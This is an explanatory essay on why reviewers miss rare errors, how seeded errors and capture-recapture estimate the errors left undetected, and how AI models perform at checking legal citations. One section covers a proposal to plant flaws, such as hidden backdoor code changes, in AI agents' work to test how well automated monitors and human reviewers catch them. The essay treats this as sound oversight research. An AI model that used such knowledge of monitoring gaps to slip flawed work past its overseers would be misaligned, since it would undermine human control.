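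The 95 per cent is probably too high, because some reviewers are much weaker than others. The same calculation for Godlee's eight errors implies that 10 per cent of reviewers would find nothing, and 16 per cent did. Even so, a reviewer is much more likely to notice a problem in a document with many errors than in a document with one. Deloitte's AI-assisted report for the Australian government had so many false references that finding one led people to the others. As AI models improve, a faulty document is more likely to contain one error and nothing else to arouse suspicion.

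Errors were plentiful in the journal experiments, so rarity cannot explain why reviewers missed most of them. When errors are rare, reviewers may catch an even smaller share. Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity in two kinds of task, waiting for a brief signal and searching a picture that stays in view.

### Waiting for the pointer to jump

During the Second World War, Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could watch a screen before starting to miss submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test in which a pointer moved round a blank clock face in small steps, one a second. Twelve times in each half hour, it jumped twice the usual distance, and the watcher had to press a key. The session lasted two hours. In results published in 1948, people missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each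 half hour after that. Psychologists call this decline in performance over time the *vigilance decrement*.

Researchers still disagree about why attention declines during long monitoring tasks. On one account, sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource faster than the brain can restore it. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews defended this view in 2008, pointing out that people rate such tasks as demanding and stressful. On the rival account, the task offers too little to hold people's attention, so they start responding automatically and think about something else. Rest should help on either account, so evidence that breaks help does not show which is right. The accounts differ more on how to change the task. If reviewers are depleted, a manager should make each item easier to judge. If they are underloaded, it would be better to give them more to do, such as writing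 down a reason for each approval.

An error in a document stays on the page, unlike the signal on Mackworth's clock, which vanished after a second. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction for X-rays, which stay on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A reviewer whose attention lapses on page 40 can reread it. Research on visual search is therefore a closer match to document review, though people miss rare targets in those studies too.

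### Tools in a suitcase

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published the best-known experiment in 2005. People looked at a series of pictures made to resemble airport X-rays and decided whether each contained a tool among other everyday objects. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools. When a tool appeared in 10 per cent of the pictures, they missed 16 per cent, and when it appeared in 1 per cent they missed 30 per cent. This is the *low-prevalence effect*. (Prevalence is the share of items that contain a target, or in a review, an error.)

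Other researchers have since found the effect in professionals. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible to it, and drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

People also miss rare kinds of target when targets overall are not so rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. Thirty of these each appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, and players spotted them only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time. A reviewer who finds a clumsy phrase on every page of an AI's draft may likewise miss the one reversed conclusion.

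### Raising the bar for an objection

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates two reasons people miss a bad item. They may be unable to tell it from a good one, or they may demand more evidence before they object.

Suppose each item a reviewer reads produces some amount of suspicion, *x*. Suspicion averages 0 for good items and *d*′ for bad ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The distance between the averages, *d*′, is the reviewer's *sensitivity*. The reviewer objects whenever *x* exceeds a threshold, *t*. Raising *t* reduces false alarms and increases misses, but doesn't change *d*′.

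The best place for the threshold depends on how common errors are. Let *p* be the prevalence, *C*ₘ the cost of missing an error, and *C*ₐ the cost of a false alarm. Objecting to an item has an expected cost of *C*ₐ times the probability that the item is good, and staying silent has an expected cost of *C*ₘ times the probability that it is bad. The reviewer should object when silence would cost more, which by Bayes' rule means when

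P(*x* | bad) / P(*x* | good) > [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (*C*ₐ / *C*ₘ).

The left side measures how many times more likely that level of suspicion is for a bad item than for a good one. If the two mistakes are equally serious, this ratio must reach 1 before a reviewer should call an item bad when 50 per cent of items are bad, 9 when 10 per cent are, and 99 when 1 per cent are. A reviewer who rarely sees errors is therefore right to demand more evidence, and will miss more errors as a result.

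Results from a close variant of the tool search fit this account well. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff had ten people look for tools at three levels of prevalence and recorded both kinds of mistake. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first three, using the group averages. The threshold column shows how far the threshold is above the midpoint between good and bad items.

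| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | Sensitivity (*d*′) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.37 |

Misses tripled, but people could tell the pictures apart as well as before. They only needed stronger evidence before saying yes. According to the formula, going from 50 to 2 per cent prevalence should multiply the required strength of evidence by 49, but these people multiplied it by only about 19. These numbers are rough because the false alarm rates are based on a handful of mistakes.

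*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a much larger body of data, combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Low prevalence raised the threshold by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), a very large effect. The difference in sensitivity was 0.13 (interval −0.11 to 0.37), so it may well be zero. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift in threshold may be smaller than 1.80. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that journals passed over weaker results, and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

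If reviewers miss rare errors because their threshold for reporting an error shifts, changing the consequences of misses and false alarms makes more sense than urging reviewers to concentrate harder. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at 1 per cent prevalence is the same as the best threshold at 50 per cent prevalence when the two are equally bad. An organisation may well weigh them that way, but the reviewer often has different incentives, because a false alarm annoys a colleague today and a missed error may never be traced back to the person who missed it.

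Changing what reviewers expect can also help them catch rare errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group to get people to miss fewer rare targets, including forcing them to slow down and having them search in pairs. Only one attempt worked. The researchers interrupted long runs of pictures, most of which had no target, with short bursts in which targets were common, and told people during the bursts whether they were right. People were then readier to report a target in the next long run, so they found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

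Caruso and colleagues found that when targets are rare throughout, telling people after every picture whether they were right makes their threshold for reporting a target rise more, probably because most of the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of AI work rarely get feedback on each item, so the laboratory figures may overstate how much rarity affects them. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead began to count milder cases as targets when clear ones became scarce. Reviewers might similarly start to treat matters of taste as errors.

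### Hasty answers and wandering minds

Fleck and Mitroff thought that people often saw the rare tool just after pressing the key for "no tool" out of habit, rather than overlooking it. To test this, they gave ten other people a key that reversed the previous answer. Before corrections, this group missed 8, 19 and 27 per cent of the tools at 50, 10 and 2 per cent prevalence, much like the first group. After corrections, it missed 4, 10 and 10 per cent, and the differences between prevalence levels were no longer statistically significant. At the lowest prevalence, people corrected well over half of their misses. Across all prevalence levels, 94 per cent of corrections were of misses.

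This is a good objection to the laboratory figures, which came from people who answered in under three seconds and went through 1,400 pictures, but it is less convincing as a claim that rarity does not matter. A rise from 4 to 10 per cent is more than a doubling, and a test of ten people who each saw 20 rare tools was too small to show whether it was real. Wolfe's group had already tried penalising people for answering too fast, and misses had stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff suggested that those people may have just waited before starting to search. In 2009 Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported that people still frequently missed some types of rare target when they could correct themselves.

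Eye-tracking studies give stronger evidence that haste is not the only cause. People often never look directly at a rare target, and when they do, they are more likely to dismiss it than a common one. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) describes those results and proposes mind wandering as a further explanation. In the study, 60 people searched for a T among L shapes in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10 per cent of the displays for some people and in 50 per cent for the others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else.

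People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and on displays with a target, minds wandered more in the group that rarely saw one. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, knowing the prevalence added little to most of their predictions. They cautiously conclude that prevalence acts largely through mind wandering but probably has some direct effect too. Because they randomly assigned prevalence but not mind wandering, something else, such as tiredness, could have caused both the wandering and the misses. The result fits the underload account of vigilance better than the depletion account, although a tired person's mind may wander too.

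Each explanation suggests a different way to organise a review. If haste is the problem, reviewers need a chance to take back an approval. Someone reading a report has that chance until they sign it off, but someone clicking through an AI agent's requests for permission may not, because the agent acts at once. If reviewers' minds wander, shorter sessions or requiring an active response to each item should help.

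A second look also helps if misses happen at random. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues tested this by showing people the same display twice (*In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, 2024). If misses are random, someone who misses 30 per cent of targets should miss the same target twice only 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Most misses in their letter searches were random.

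Some errors in documents seem much harder to find than others. In the stem cell paper, 82 per cent of the 260 readers missed even the discrepancy noticed most often, and all of them missed one that implied an impossible negative score on a heart failure scale. If every discrepancy had been equally easy to find, the chance of all 260 missing a particular one would have been about four in a million. A second reading helps most with errors that a reader could easily have seen the first time, and much less with those that nearly everyone overlooks.

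### A thousand AI outputs

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 short AI outputs, such as contract summaries, and 10 per cent of them contain one error each. A newer model then cuts that share to 1 per cent. The miss rates in the table come from the 2005 tool search.

| Outputs with an error | Errors made | Miss rate | Errors caught | Errors that escape | Outputs checked per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
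| 10% | 100 | 16% | 84 | 16 | 12 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 7 | 3 | 143 |

The better model makes 90 per cent fewer errors, 10 instead of 100, but the number that escape review falls by 81 per cent, from 16 to 3. If the reviewer had kept missing only 16 per cent, between one and two would have escaped. The organisation is still better off with the better model, because even if the reviewer missed all 10 errors, fewer would escape than before. But the reviewer now stops 7 errors instead of 84 for the same amount of reading. A manager may reasonably wonder whether to keep paying for the review, and the answer depends on how much harm those seven errors would have done.

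The miss rates in this example are optimistic, since the journal reviewers missed about 70 per cent of major errors when errors were common. In the tool search, the odds of a miss rose from 16:84 to 30:70, a factor of about 2.25. The same factor would raise a 70 per cent miss rate to 84 per cent. Then 70 errors would escape with the older model and about 8 with the newer one, instead of the 7 that would escape if the miss rate stayed at 70 per cent. For a reviewer who already misses most errors, rarity adds little to the number that escape, and raising the catch rate in general would help far more.

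Both versions assume that the remaining errors are as easy to see as the old ones. But as a model improves, its most obvious mistakes may disappear first. If ten subtler errors remain and the reviewer misses 60 per cent of them rather than 30 per cent, six escape instead of three. People also tend to check a system less when they trust it, which could raise the miss rate further.

The example's most important assumption is that figures from visual search carry over to reading. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists tasks that show the effect, including letter searches, baggage images, mammograms and driving hazards, and all of them are visual. In the tool search, people knew what they were looking for and could recognise it at a glance. A reviewer often does not know what kind of error to expect, and may need a fact they do not have. There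 is some evidence that prevalence also matters for text. Bottoms and colleagues found that people caught more Moses-type distorted questions when such questions were common. That supports the direction of the change in the table, but not its size. The share of errors a contract reviewer misses might rise from 16 per cent to 20 per cent, or to 60 per cent.

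## How can the errors that reviewers miss be counted?

The estimate of how many errors would escape from a thousand AI outputs used miss rates from people looking for tools in pictures of luggage. An organisation that reviews contract summaries needs the miss rate of its own reviewers. It can't calculate this from its records, which list only the errors that somebody found. It can estimate the rate by planting a known number of errors and counting how many the reviewers find, or by comparing the errors that two reviewers find separately.

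### Planting known errors

A *seeded error* is an error that someone deliberately puts into material to measure how many errors reviewers find. In 1970 the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg suggested hiding bugs in programs, mainly to train and motivate programmers, who would know that there were errors to find and that they hadn't made them. He took the idea from a radar system that showed its operators artificial events to keep them alert. Harlan Mills of IBM soon used seeded bugs to estimate how many real ones were left.

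To apply the method to a document, someone who will not review it adds, say, 20 errors to a copy and keeps a list. The reviewers check the copy in their usual way without seeing the list. Suppose they report 8 of the seeded errors and 12 real ones. Their catch rate on the seeded errors is 8/20, or 40 per cent. If they are equally good at finding real errors, the 12 they found are also 40 per cent of the total. The document therefore had 12/0.4 = 30 real errors, and 18 are still in it. If reviewers find *s* of *S* seeded errors and *r* real ones, then

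estimated real errors = *r* × *S* / *s*.

Twenty seeds give only a rough estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a catch rate of 8 in 20 runs from about 22 to 61 per cent. Dividing the 12 real errors found by each end of that interval gives a total of 20 to 55, so between 8 and 43 could remain. Even that range is too narrow, because the number of real errors found also depends on chance. With 100 seeds, of which reviewers found 40, the interval for the catch rate would narrow to 31 to 50 per cent.

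Planting a hundred errors in one report would make the reviewers look better than they normally are, though, because people catch more errors when errors are common. An organisation can avoid this by spreading the planted errors thinly, but that takes time. If 2 per cent of contract summaries contain a planted error, 100 errors require 5,000 summaries, which would take a reviewer who checks 40 a day 125 working days.

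The calculation also assumes that seeded errors are as hard to find as real ones. If the reviewers in the example catch 40 per cent of the seeds but only 20 per cent of the real errors, the 12 real errors they found came from a total of 60, and 48 remain instead of 18. Someone inventing errors may well produce misspelt names and wrong sums, whereas a language model's errors tend to fit their context. Reusing mistakes that an AI really made is better, but those mistakes are available only because somebody caught them, so they are probably easier to find than the ones nobody has caught.

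It helps to estimate each kind of error separately. Suppose that 10 of the 20 seeds were wrong figures and 10 were claims that the cited source didn't support, and that reviewers found 7 of the figures and 1 of the unsupported claims. If their 12 real catches were 9 wrong figures and 3 unsupported claims, the estimate is 9/0.7, or about 13, wrong figures and 3/0.1 = 30 unsupported claims. The total is 43 errors, compared with 30 when the two kinds are pooled. The second number is unreliable because it depends on a single caught seed. If the reviewers had caught none of those ten seeds, the formula would have given no estimate, because it would have meant dividing by zero. Seeding can show that reviewers don't notice a kind of error, but it can't show how many real errors of that kind there are, or anything about kinds that nobody thought to plant.

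### Comparing what two reviewers find

Biologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many fish live in a lake, and they use a method called *capture-recapture* to estimate the number. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then take a second catch and see what share of it is marked. If they marked 50 fish and a tenth of the second catch is marked, the lake holds about 500. C. G. Johannes Petersen was the first to use the method, and Frederick Lincoln described the calculation in 1930.

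In a document, each reviewer's list of errors serves as one catch, and an error on both lists is a marked fish. Let the reviewers find *n*₁ and *n*₂ errors, with *m* in common, and let *N* be the unknown total. If they work independently, the second reviewer should find the same share of the first reviewer's errors as of all the errors, so *m*/*n*₁ = *n*₂/*N*. Rearranging gives

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

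Nobody has to plant errors, so it doesn't matter whether artificial errors resemble real ones. But the result depends heavily on how many errors both reviewers find. In the table, one reviewer always finds 12 errors and the other 10, and only the number found by both changes.

| Errors both found | Errors at least one found | Estimated total | Estimated still unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 30 | 12 |
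| 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 8 | 14 | 15 | 1 |

This estimate is also rough because the counts are small. A common correction, the Chapman formula, adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. With six shared errors, it gives 19.4, and a 95 per cent interval would run from the 16 errors already found to about 25. Someone also has to decide whether two differently worded comments describe the same error. If two matching pairs were missed, the overlap would fall from six to four and the estimate would rise from 20 to 30.

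A large overlap can mean that the reviewers have found nearly everything or that they know the same things. Suppose a document contains 100 errors, and catching each one requires knowing a different fact. Two reviewers each know 30 of those facts and, as in the simple model of an incidental catch, have a 40 per cent chance of noticing and reporting an error when they know the fact. Each finds 12 errors on average. If their knowledge is unrelated, they will have about 1.44 catches in common, and the formula gives 12 × 12 / 1.44 = 100, which is right. If they know the same 30 facts, they will have about 4.8 catches in common, and the formula gives 12 × 12 / 4.8 = 30.

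This pair could have recognised only 30 of the 100 errors. The other 70 don't affect the estimate, because neither reviewer could have found them. The pair will find about 19 errors and conclude that 11 are left, when 81 actually remain.

Reviewers with completely different knowledge cause the opposite problem. A lawyer and a programmer who each know 30 facts that the other doesn't will catch none of the same errors, so the basic formula divides by zero and Chapman's version estimates 168 errors. Choosing reviewers with different backgrounds helps catch more errors, but it makes their overlap a poor guide to how many are left.

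Software engineers have used capture-recapture since Eick and colleagues treated each inspector's findings as a separate catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on checking a formal mathematical proof, describes how Eick's team applied it to 13 reviews of planned software features. Nobody knew how many defects those plans contained, so the results could not show whether the estimates were right. Briand and colleagues could test the method better because they used four requirements documents into which researchers had put back 15 to 29 known defects each. They analysed the inspections of 12 professionals in one experiment and 13 in another. The writers had originally made the defects, or they were found later in development, so they were more realistic than invented ones.

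Two reviewers are probably too few for a usable estimate. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum at four inspectors. Researchers have also replaced the basic formula with more flexible ones. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) cites a systematic review that identified three estimators as the most effective in software engineering. Two of them account for differences in how hard errors are to find, and one accounts for differences in reviewers' ability.

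One of the three is the jackknife, which uses the number of errors that only one reviewer found. A high number suggests that more errors remain unfound. In the simplest form of the method, if four reviewers find 20 errors between them, 8 of which only one person noticed, the estimated total is 20 + 8 × 3/4 = 26. This allows to some extent for errors that reviewers seldom find, but no formula can allow for errors that none of the reviewers could have recognised. An incidental catch would expose errors of this second kind.

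### False weapons in real luggage

Airports seed errors on a far larger scale than any publisher or law firm. With *threat image projection*, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the pictures of 1 to 4 per cent of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictitious. If it was, the screener looks at the bag again without it. In the European Union, screeners whose score falls below a set level must take extra training. The principle is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

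The largest test of whether the scores are reliable comes from a European airport where 728 screeners saw about 1.2 million projected images in four years. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues split each screener's results into two random halves and checked whether the halves agreed. It took roughly 100 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. That is enough to compare groups, but for decisions about individuals the researchers recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. Over the four years the screeners' scores rose and became more alike, so telling them apart required more and more images. The screeners may have improved or grown familiar with the stored weapon images.

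Buser and colleagues also had the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners found 79 per cent of them. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 per cent better odds of passing a covert test, so the scores are related to real detection. But screeners found a larger share of the projected items than of the real ones, so a screener's projection score probably overstates the share of real items they would find.

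Some of the false weapons are too obvious. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged 34 per cent unrealistic because the weapon seemed to pass through another object, lay at an odd angle, or was somewhere no terrorist would have put it. One image showed a gun lying on top of a small purse. They judged 65 per cent of images unrealistic when the software had added the weapon to loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent when it had added the weapon to a bag. An error pasted into a finished report could stand out in the same way if its style or level of detail differs from the text around it.

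An organisation that seeds its documents should therefore expect to learn which reviewers, tasks or months are worse than others well before it learns how many errors remain. Airports already use projected images to follow performance over time. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when screeners were busy. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports a four-month field study in which screeners worked for up to an hour at a time, and their detection rate declined over the session only when they had to judge many images a minute. European rules limit screening to 20 minutes at a stretch, but Buser suggests that 30 to 40 might be acceptable. Real weapons are too rare to study this question without seeded items.

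### Does seeding keep reviewers alert?

Planting errors might also improve the review, because it makes rare errors less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students looked for a T among L shapes, with a T in 10 per cent of the ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that each contained a T, and pointed it out afterwards, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any more false alarms. Students also improved in a later experiment without the feedback, so they seem to have benefited mainly from expecting more Ts.

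The benefit did not spread to other targets. In another of these experiments, students looked for either a T or an O, and when every extra display contained the same letter, they got better at finding only that letter. A reviewer who keeps finding seeded wrong dates may similarly get better at spotting them but remain as likely as before to miss a false quotation. The researchers add that airports might struggle to plant the full range of possible weapons often enough. The range of errors in AI-written text is surely wider.

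A simulation of breast cancer screening was less encouraging. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared two ways of using the same amount of labour. In one, two people looked at every image, and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person looked at each image, and the researchers filled the time saved with extra images that all contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 per cent. People in the second were readier to report a target. They probably caught more, but they also appeared to raise more false alarms, and Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that they were better at telling images with a target from those without. With only seven pairs of observers in each experiment, the study could have missed a modest gain. Chen and Howe nevertheless advised against a clinical trial.

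Evidence from working airports is more favourable but hard to examine because the performance data are classified. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, earlier research found that threat detection rose in airports that adopted the projection system, compared with airports that had not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fictitious item. They recommend continuing covert tests, partly so that screeners keep expecting real threats.

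Seeding errors probably makes reviewers more willing to object, which is useful where a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, but it can't give them facts they don't know.

### A hundred errors in ten psychology papers

Researchers can use seeded errors to test AI reviewers too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors, ten in each of 10 psychology papers, and gave the papers to several versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and to two commercial reviewing services. The errors included problems with statistics, study design and claims about causes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71, and the commercial service Reviewer3 found the fewest, 30. Together the systems found 93. The human reviewers in the medical-journal experiments found far smaller shares, but they reviewed different papers with different errors, so the figures don't show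 that AI is the better reviewer.

All seven errors that no system found were omissions. For one of them, Litvak had removed a paper's statements about registering its plans in advance and about reporting every measure and exclusion. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked. If the eleven systems in Litvak's results had missed errors independently, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. They all missed seven in a hundred, which is far too many to be chance, so they must share some blind spots.

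When Litvak ran the general-purpose models on the same papers three times, the repeat runs found nearly all the same errors and no new ones. Someone who treated two runs of GPT-5.5 as independent reviewers would get 71 errors from each, almost all in common. Capture-recapture would then put the total at about 71, and the review would look complete even though 29 errors were still in the papers.

The 71 per cent depends on this set of errors as much as on the model. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly every error, and he made it harder by deleting passages as well as altering them. An AI system judged which comments matched which planted errors, and Litvak checked only a sample of the results, so a few of the errors or matches may be wrong. He also didn't measure false positives. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments while finding its 71 errors. The other comments may include real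 faults in the original papers as well as false alarms, and a person would have to check them all to find out.

Litvak considers using the results to estimate which errors are common in real papers. If the systems catch only a tenth of some kind of error, one could assume that real papers contain ten times as many of them as the systems report. This applies the seeding formula to one kind of error at a time, and he points out that it fails for kinds no system can catch.

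### Seeding the review inside AI companies

In November 2026 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed seeding errors into AI companies' own work. AI agents now do much of the research and programming at these companies, and other AI systems monitor them. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week and that, after automated filtering, people review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to plant flaws throughout the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden way into the system, and count how many get past both the monitors and the people.

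Planting the flaws at the start of the process matters because a company that gave a flawed code change directly to its human reviewers would learn how well they judge what they see, but not how many flaws never reach them. Suppose the monitors flag 90 per cent of planted flaws, the filter passes 10 per cent of those to a person, and the person recognises 80 per cent of the flaws they receive. The whole process then catches 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 7.2 per cent of the planted flaws, even though the monitors and the person each catch at least 80 per cent of those they see. If the company recorded where each planted flaw was lost, it would see that it should fix the filter before training the reviewers.

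Outside testers, including Apollo, have already planted failures to test the automated monitors. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has run a comparable test of the human reviewers, or at least not publicly. They cite as precedents airport screening and American clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't. They also propose planting flawed recommendations in major decisions, such as whether to release a model, to see how often the people responsible reject them. They concede that such tests probably overstate how well reviewers do in ordinary work, since people behave differently when they suspect a test.

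### Measuring the part that chance knowledge plays

A catch rate from seeded errors counts both the errors reviewers found by following the procedure and those they found because they happened to know something. To separate the two, the organiser could seed errors that each conflict with one particular fact, test separately whether each reviewer knows that fact, and compare the catch rate for reviewers who knew it with the rate for those who didn't.

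Suppose 20 reviewers each check the same document with 20 such errors, which gives 400 chances to catch an error. In 120 of these, the reviewer knows the relevant fact. The results in the table are invented.

| | Reviewer knew the fact | Reviewer did not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Chances to catch an error | 120 | 280 |
| Errors caught | 54 | 28 |
| Catch rate | 45% | 10% |

Reviewers who lacked the fact still caught 10 per cent, perhaps by looking something up. If knowledge had made no difference, the others would have caught 10 per cent as well, or 12 errors out of 120. They caught 54, so about 42 of the 82 catches, roughly half, depended on what a reviewer happened to know. With *k* for the share of chances in which the reviewer knew the fact, and *c*₁ and *c*₀ for the catch rates with and without it, the share of catches due to knowledge is

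*k*(*c*₁ − *c*₀) / [*k c*₁ + (1 − *k*)*c*₀].

The organiser could test people's knowledge several weeks before the review and bury the relevant questions among many others. A test just before the review would remind people of the facts they need, while one afterwards would misclassify anyone who had picked up a false fact from an error they overlooked. Reviewers should also note what first made them suspicious of each error, since someone who knew a fact may still have found the error by opening the source.

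People who know more may also be more careful or more experienced, which would exaggerate the apparent effect of knowledge. Comparing reviewers on the same error doesn't remove this problem, but randomly assigning what they read beforehand would. Some weeks before the review, the organiser could randomly give each reviewer one of two versions of background reading, each containing half of the relevant facts. Any difference in catch rates between errors that depend on facts reviewers were given and errors that depend on facts they weren't would then come from the reading. The result would still be an approximation, because a fact read last month may come to mind more or less easily than one learned over twenty years of practice.

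The experiments on the Moses illusion already use part of this design, since they tested both what people knew and which errors they caught. But their readers had no sources to consult and no procedure to follow.

The same design can test whether a new procedure makes reviewers less dependent on what they happen to know. In the invented example, knowing the fact raised the catch rate from 10 to 45 per cent. If the organisation then told a fresh group of reviewers to look up every date and quotation, and the rates became 90 per cent without the fact and 92 per cent with it, it would hardly matter who did the review. If they became 20 and 70 per cent, reviewers would catch more errors than before, but the organisation would depend even more on choosing people who knew the fact.

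## Which checks work whatever the reviewer knows?

Reviewers who look up every date and quotation should catch much the same errors whether or not they already know the facts. A review instruction has this effect only if it meets three conditions. It must specify a claim that is plainly true or false, such as "this book exists", because a claim like "the references are sound" leaves each reviewer to decide what "sound" means. It must require the reviewer to check the claim against a source other than the work itself or their own memory. It must also cover every item, including those that look correct.

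Each condition was missing in one of the earlier examples. In the Deloitte case, the checker who passed what looked like one article listed under two different journals may have had no instruction about journals. The students who argued with GPT-4.5 had nothing to look up, and the judge in *Nuvola* opened only the key cases.

Even a check that meets all three conditions requires some judgement. The table lists four common checks in order of how much judgement they require, starting with the least.

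| Question | Where the answer is | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A catalogue or database | Whether a missing entry means a fake or a gap in the database |
| Does the quotation match? | The text of the source | Whether a small difference matters |
| Does the calculation reproduce? | The figures or code behind it | Which figures the claim is about |
| Does the source support the claim? | The source as a whole | What the claim means, and how much support is enough |

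A citation can pass one of these and fail another, as some did in GPTZero's reference checks on the KPMG report.

### Planted errors in court briefs

Liu and colleagues tested how well AI systems can carry out these checks on American court filings. They took 1,000 excerpts from briefs that lawyers had filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and put errors into half of them. They added 300 short statements of what a case had decided, which language models had written for an earlier study. The researchers checked all 300 in Westlaw, a subscription database, and found only 42 correct. Together, the excerpts and statements contain 4,499 citations, 1,107 of which have an error.

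The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5 tools for searching the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and let it take up to 30 steps on each excerpt. With these tools, GPT-5 found 84.4 per cent of the errors in the 390 excerpts set aside for testing, compared with 58.2 per cent without them. The next table gives its catch rate, which the researchers call *recall*, for each kind of error.

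| Error | How the researchers made it | Share GPT-5 found with tools |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Invented a volume, page and series of law reports | 100% |
| The name and reference belong to different cases | Swapped in the name or reference of another real case | 100% |
| The quotation is wrong | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% |
| The case did not decide that | Altered the stated ruling, or used a model's own mistake | 83.2% |
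| The page number is wrong | Chose another page of the same opinion | 52.8% |

The perfect score for nonexistent cases probably overstates GPT-5's ability to catch them, because an invented series of law reports is easier to expose than a plausible reference to a real series. The catch rate mostly falls as the check requires more judgement, but page numbers are an exception. Checking one takes hardly any judgement, but the check failed for lack of an outside source. Free databases often leave page numbers out, and about a fifth of the opinions that the AI systems retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

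GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Its *precision*, the share of flagged passages that contained an error, was only 40.8 per cent. Researchers often combine precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) into an F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high. GPT-5's F1 score was 55.0 per cent. Claude Code, an Anthropic agent running the newer model Opus 4.8, scored 68.8 per cent, with a precision of 76.1 per cent and a recall of 62.8 per cent. It found 93.5 per cent of the nonexistent cases, 71.7 per cent of the altered quotations and 66.4 per cent of the misstated rulings.

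A lawyer might still prefer GPT-5. For every 100 errors in the test, GPT-5 found 84 and flagged about 122 sound passages, while Claude Code found 63 and flagged about 20. If checking a false alarm takes a few minutes in a database and a missed error can cost thousands of dollars in sanctions, the extra false alarms are worth it. The better choice could change for ordinary briefs, where errors are much rarer than in this collection, in which about a quarter of the citations were wrong. If only one in forty were wrong and GPT-5 flagged sound passages at the same rate, it would raise well over a thousand false alarms for every 84 errors it found. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better on both counts.

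When Liu and colleagues looked into the apparent false alarms, they found more than ten real mistakes that the lawyers had made themselves, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, and corrected their answer key. A database search immediately shows a missing letter in the name of a real case, while a reader would need a good memory to notice it.

### When the database is incomplete

The test excerpts contained 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 per cent of them as errors, while GPT-5, which more often looked elsewhere, flagged 25 per cent. A reviewer who assumes that any citation missing from the database is fake will also reject genuine ones, however much law they know.

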